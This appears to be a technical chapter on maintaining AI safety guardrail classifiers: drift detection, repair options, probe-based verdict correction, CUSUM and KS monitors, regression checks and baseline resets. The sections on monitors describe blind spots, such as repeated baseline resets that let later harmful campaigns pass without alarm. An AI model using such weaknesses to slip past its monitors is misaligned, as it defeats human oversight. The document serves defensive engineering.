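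Software can also group unfamiliar conversations for people to review. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, does this for its own guardrail. The system converts each conversation into a vector and calculates its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations that are more unusual than 99% of the training data and groups similar ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, people decide whether it is a new type of harm, a harmless change or noise. This method can reveal harm that is worded innocently but concerns an unfamiliar subject, but it might miss a scam that resembles ordinary payment messages.

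### Comparing the repairs

At $40 a miss, the scam costs the example service about $6,600 a day, so speed matters as well as quality.

| Repair | Time needed | New labels needed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Minutes | Often none to correct over-blocks | Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other |
| Change the policy prompt | Hours | Enough to test the new wording | May alter verdicts under other clauses |
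| Add a correcting layer | Hours to days | Dozens to hundreds | Extra delay, and errors of its own |
| Retrain | About a day if automated, otherwise up to two weeks | Hundreds to thousands, some of them generated | New over-blocks and the return of old errors |
| Roll back | Minutes | None | Loses whatever the update had improved |

Moving the threshold works best when a model update has shifted all the scores. To repair the probes described earlier, Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set the threshold near the tenth-highest score. In all nine tests, the false positive rate returned to within 0.02 percentage points of its 1% target. Recall did not always return to its earlier level. In the worst case, it fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the repair.

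The stored prompts must all be harmless. When ten of the 1,000 were high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold ended up above the score of every harmless prompt, and recall fell below 2%. Shire and Kim also tried setting the threshold to block the same share of live traffic as before, which has a similar weakness. When the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5%, the extra violations pushed the threshold up, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

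A team can change the policy prompt only if the guardrail receives its policy as text. A new clause about the scam could be ready within hours, but the team has to rerun the whole test because the wording may affect unrelated verdicts. *Case as Judge* (2026) leaves the model and the prompt unchanged and adapts to a new policy by editing a library of past cases. The system retrieves similar cases and uses their verdicts as votes on the new item.

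A correcting layer leaves the classifier as it is and overrules or guides some of its verdicts. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), developed at Meta, uses an editable library of examples because repeated fine-tuning was slow and expensive. But a library that contains only reasons to block can make the system block harmless requests. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores the conditions for blocking an attack together with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless request. In tests with AI agents, learning from such pairs cut false refusals from 29.3% to 13.2%. The team can delete a faulty entry, which it can't do with a faulty change to a model's weights. The full Membrane system took about 13 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware, and a simpler version took about two.

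Retraining can teach a guardrail to detect a new type of harm, but the guardrail may also start refusing more harmless requests. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on a small set of cases from several attacks, including harmless counterparts. Its false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, rose from 18.7% to 85.1%. Adding their memory layer to a different model reduced that model's false refusals on the same questions from 56.9% to 33.5%, still above Llama Guard 3's rate before fine-tuning. *Rapid Response* (2024), however, found that a guardrail fine-tuned on a few examples of a new attack still refused few ordinary requests.

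The choice of retraining data affects how often the updated guardrail blocks harmless content. For each new threat, Sangfor's system has language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. It keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some that it handles well. Ming and colleagues found that an update on gambling had a false positive rate of 8.8% without these easier examples and 1.5% with them. Xin and colleagues also included harmless examples that the guardrail had probably blocked by mistake in their retraining data.

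Sangfor's automated updates took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas its staff had needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language.

Automated retraining still depends on detecting the problem. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a single guardrail on ten attacks in turn and reported that the guardrail blocked 98% to 100% of them on average. But when Ming and colleagues tested the method on two new types of misinformation, its detector flagged nothing as unusual, so the guardrail never adapted.

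Rolling back helps only if an update caused the problem. Vaughan (2026) describes an incident with version 0.144.0 of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, that forced an emergency rollback within four days.

Rolling back would not stop the scam, and moving the threshold would do little because the scam messages score like ordinary ones. The service could write a rule against the scam's payment links the same day, then retrain the guardrail. If the rule stops 60% of the scams, it saves about $3,900 a day until the retrained guardrail is ready, minus the cost of the legitimate messages the rule blocks.

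### Regime-Conditional Verification

Regime-Conditional Verification, which Sandoval and Topcu published in August 2026, adds a small probe that both monitors a classifier and helps correct its verdicts, without changing the classifier itself. The probe uses the vector of internal numbers behind each verdict to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct under the company's policy. If the probability is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

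Safe and unsafe verdicts have separate probes. Each probe multiplies every number in the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The two probes need different weights because the signs that a classifier has missed a threat differ from the signs that it has overreacted to a medical question.

A shared probe can also give misleading probabilities. Suppose that at a certain probe score, 90% of safe verdicts are correct but only 40% of unsafe ones. If 80% of the items with that score have safe verdicts, the shared estimate is

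0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

The system would then keep all the unsafe verdicts at that score, even though most of them are wrong.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the method on three classifiers and two datasets. Separate probes agreed with the policy labels more often than a shared probe in all 60 comparisons. Nearly all of the gain came from the separate weights, and converting scores to probabilities separately for each verdict added almost nothing. The method caught 29% to 81% of the violations that the classifiers had missed. The change in the share of harmless items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0.

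#### Detecting simulated attacks

The monitor counts verdicts with a low estimated probability of being correct and uses a CUSUM test to add up any excess over the expected number. To test it, Sandoval and Topcu took recorded traffic that Llama Guard 3 was checking and added one type of harm at a time, always a type the probes had not been trained on. The added type's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items.

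The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 simulated campaigns, ten for each of ten types of harm. The median attack share at the first alarm was 11.5%. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without an attack.

A KS test on the classifier's ordinary scores caught all 100 campaigns too, at a median attack share of 13.4%, with no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. The delay is about 1,200 items, or less than an hour of the example service's traffic. The researchers set their limit on false alarms for runs of 19,000 items, which is about 14 hours of that traffic. At the same rate, the new monitor would give the service roughly two false alarms a week. The KS test therefore looks better for detection alone. The experiment doesn't show whether either monitor would detect a scam that stays at 0.5% of traffic.

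#### Repairing the layer

After an alarm, the method refits the probes on 300 newly labelled items, with attacks at their current share, and tests them on another 300 labelled items. The update passes if recall has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points from its level before the attack and the over-block rate has risen by no more than 5 points. If the update fails, the method can add 300 more training labels up to three times, for a maximum of 1,500 labels in total.

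In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, 79 ended in a successful repair within this budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, which would take one of the example service's reviewers 50 hours. When the researchers let the audit continue until they ran out of data, using up to 3,720 labels, 87 episodes passed. The method sends the rest to retraining, but the researchers did the retraining for only one of them.

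Many successful repairs did not improve recall. Compared with the unrepaired layer, recall rose in only 44 of the 79 repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The test compared each update with performance before the attack, so an update could pass without improving recall if the unrepaired layer was already close to that level. Median recall before the repair was 79% in episodes that passed and 71% in those that failed.

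Chance also affected the results, because recall measured on 300 items had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. Eight episodes switched between pass and fail only because the researchers drew different labels. The retrained episode may also have failed by chance. Retraining raised the classifier's recall from 76% to 83% but increased over-blocks from 4.7% to 7.5%, and refitting the probes brought over-blocks down to about 3%. On a larger test of 2,820 items, however, refitted probes met the standard without retraining.

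The example service couldn't copy this procedure directly. A random sample of 300 exchanges would contain only one or two violations, so the service would have to sample by score, as in an ordinary audit. It would also need a much stricter limit on over-blocks, because a rise of 5 percentage points would add 49,750 a month, about ten times the total it can accept.

The evidence has other limits. The researchers simulated the drift by adding known types of harm on a fixed schedule, and they tested monitoring and repair on only one classifier. All the data are single exchanges in English. The labels came from GPT-5-Nano, and the probes may have learned some of its mistakes. On the dataset used for the repair tests, the method raised Llama Guard 3's agreement with GPT-5-Nano from 92.3% to 94.3% but lowered its agreement with human labels from 95.0% to 94.6%.

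The method also needs access to the classifier's internal vectors, which a hosted service may not provide. Probes given only the classifier's score caught 10% of the violations that Llama Guard 3 had missed on that dataset, compared with 35% for probes given the full vectors.

### Checking for new over-blocks and old errors

A repair can fix the errors behind an alarm and cause others. Software engineers guard against this with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a useful measure for classifiers, the negative flip rate:

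negative flip rate = items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all items

In the earlier comparison of two guardrails on 400 violating items, the new one fixed 16 misses and introduced 4, so recall rose from 90% to 93% and the negative flip rate was 1%. Someone should read the four new misses, because four failures of the same type are more worrying than four unrelated ones. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests running this check on the development data or on a set of critical cases.

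An updated classifier can perform better on average and still make negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old version classified correctly. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that retraining on a larger dataset can produce a better classifier with many negative flips. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), they are most likely when a classifier gains new categories. This is a particular risk for guardrails that name the type of harm, since teams often add a category after discovering a new type.

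Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. When Sandoval and Topcu retrained Llama Guard 3 five times on the same data, 4 to 8 of 1,290 separate test items changed from right to wrong in each run, and 3 to 8 changed from wrong to right.

The update also needs a test on harmless items that resemble the new harm. For the scam, these could be genuine invoices and payment reminders. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5's safeguards in mid-2026 shows why. The Miami Herald reports that a new classifier blocked a jailbreak technique found by Amazon in more than 99% of cases, and that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the classifier before release. But the classifier also produced more false positives on routine coding and debugging requests. Anthropic had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it adapted its classifiers to new threats.

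### Adding the new failures to the test set

The team should add new failures to the test set as a separate, dated block. Before the repair begins, it should split them by family between the tuning and held-out data, as it did with the original items. The block should also include harmless items similar to the failures.

Sangfor's results show how to keep scores comparable. Ming and colleagues created a test for each new threat, ran the original guardrail on every new test, and kept using the same general benchmarks. The table shows F1 scores on two of the new tests and on Aegis, one of the general benchmarks.

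| Guardrail version | Territorial misinformation | Gambling | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.6% | 52.4% | 86.3% |
| Second update (added territorial misinformation) | 99.0% | 55.5% | 86.7% |
| Fourth update (added gambling) | 99.4% | 98.6% | 87.1% |
| Sixth update | 99.1% | 98.2% | 88.5% |

Scores within a column are comparable because the items stay the same. The large gains apply only to the new threats, which Sangfor selected because its guardrail was letting them through. The total gain on Aegis over six updates was about two percentage points. The fourth update also lowered F1 on another general benchmark by four points, a drop the team would have missed if it had tested only for gambling.

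### Releasing the update and resetting the baseline

The team can first release the update to a small share of users and watch for a rise in blocks or appeals. The previous version should remain available. Sangfor trains every version from the same base model, so it can discard a bad update without carrying its effects into the next one.

After a repair, the monitor needs new reference values. If the example service's guardrail now catches all the scams, its block rate rises from 1.4% to 1.9%, and a chart with the old baseline would keep raising alarms even though the repair worked. Before changing the baseline, the team should confirm with an audit that the guardrail's error rates are acceptable. Otherwise, the monitor will treat unresolved errors as normal.

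Repeated resets can also make a monitor less sensitive. Sandoval and Topcu tested this in five chains of simulated campaigns, each with a different type of harm. After every successful repair, they kept the latest attack in the reference traffic, in the same proportion as when the alarm sounded, and recalibrated the monitor. The chains reached 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 successful repairs. Three ended when no repair passed the test, and two when a new campaign failed to trigger an alarm.

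The monitor missed two campaigns, involving fraud and material harm, although it had caught both types every time in the single-campaign test. By the time of these campaigns, earlier attacks made up 54% of the reference traffic in one chain and 43% in the other, so many doubtful verdicts already counted as normal. Without an alarm, there was no audit, so the researchers could not tell whether the campaigns had raised the error rate.

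A service can reduce this risk by keeping the original baseline on a second chart and continuing its scheduled audits when no alarm sounds. It should also test each repair against the original standard before release. In the chains, the score of each accepted repair became the standard for the next one, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Four repairs could therefore each pass while together lowering measured recall by 20 points. Sangfor's release rule has the same weakness, because it allows F1 on an earlier threat to fall by up to 5 points from the previous version. Sangfor's scores have held up so far, but also comparing every update with the original standard would catch a gradual decline.
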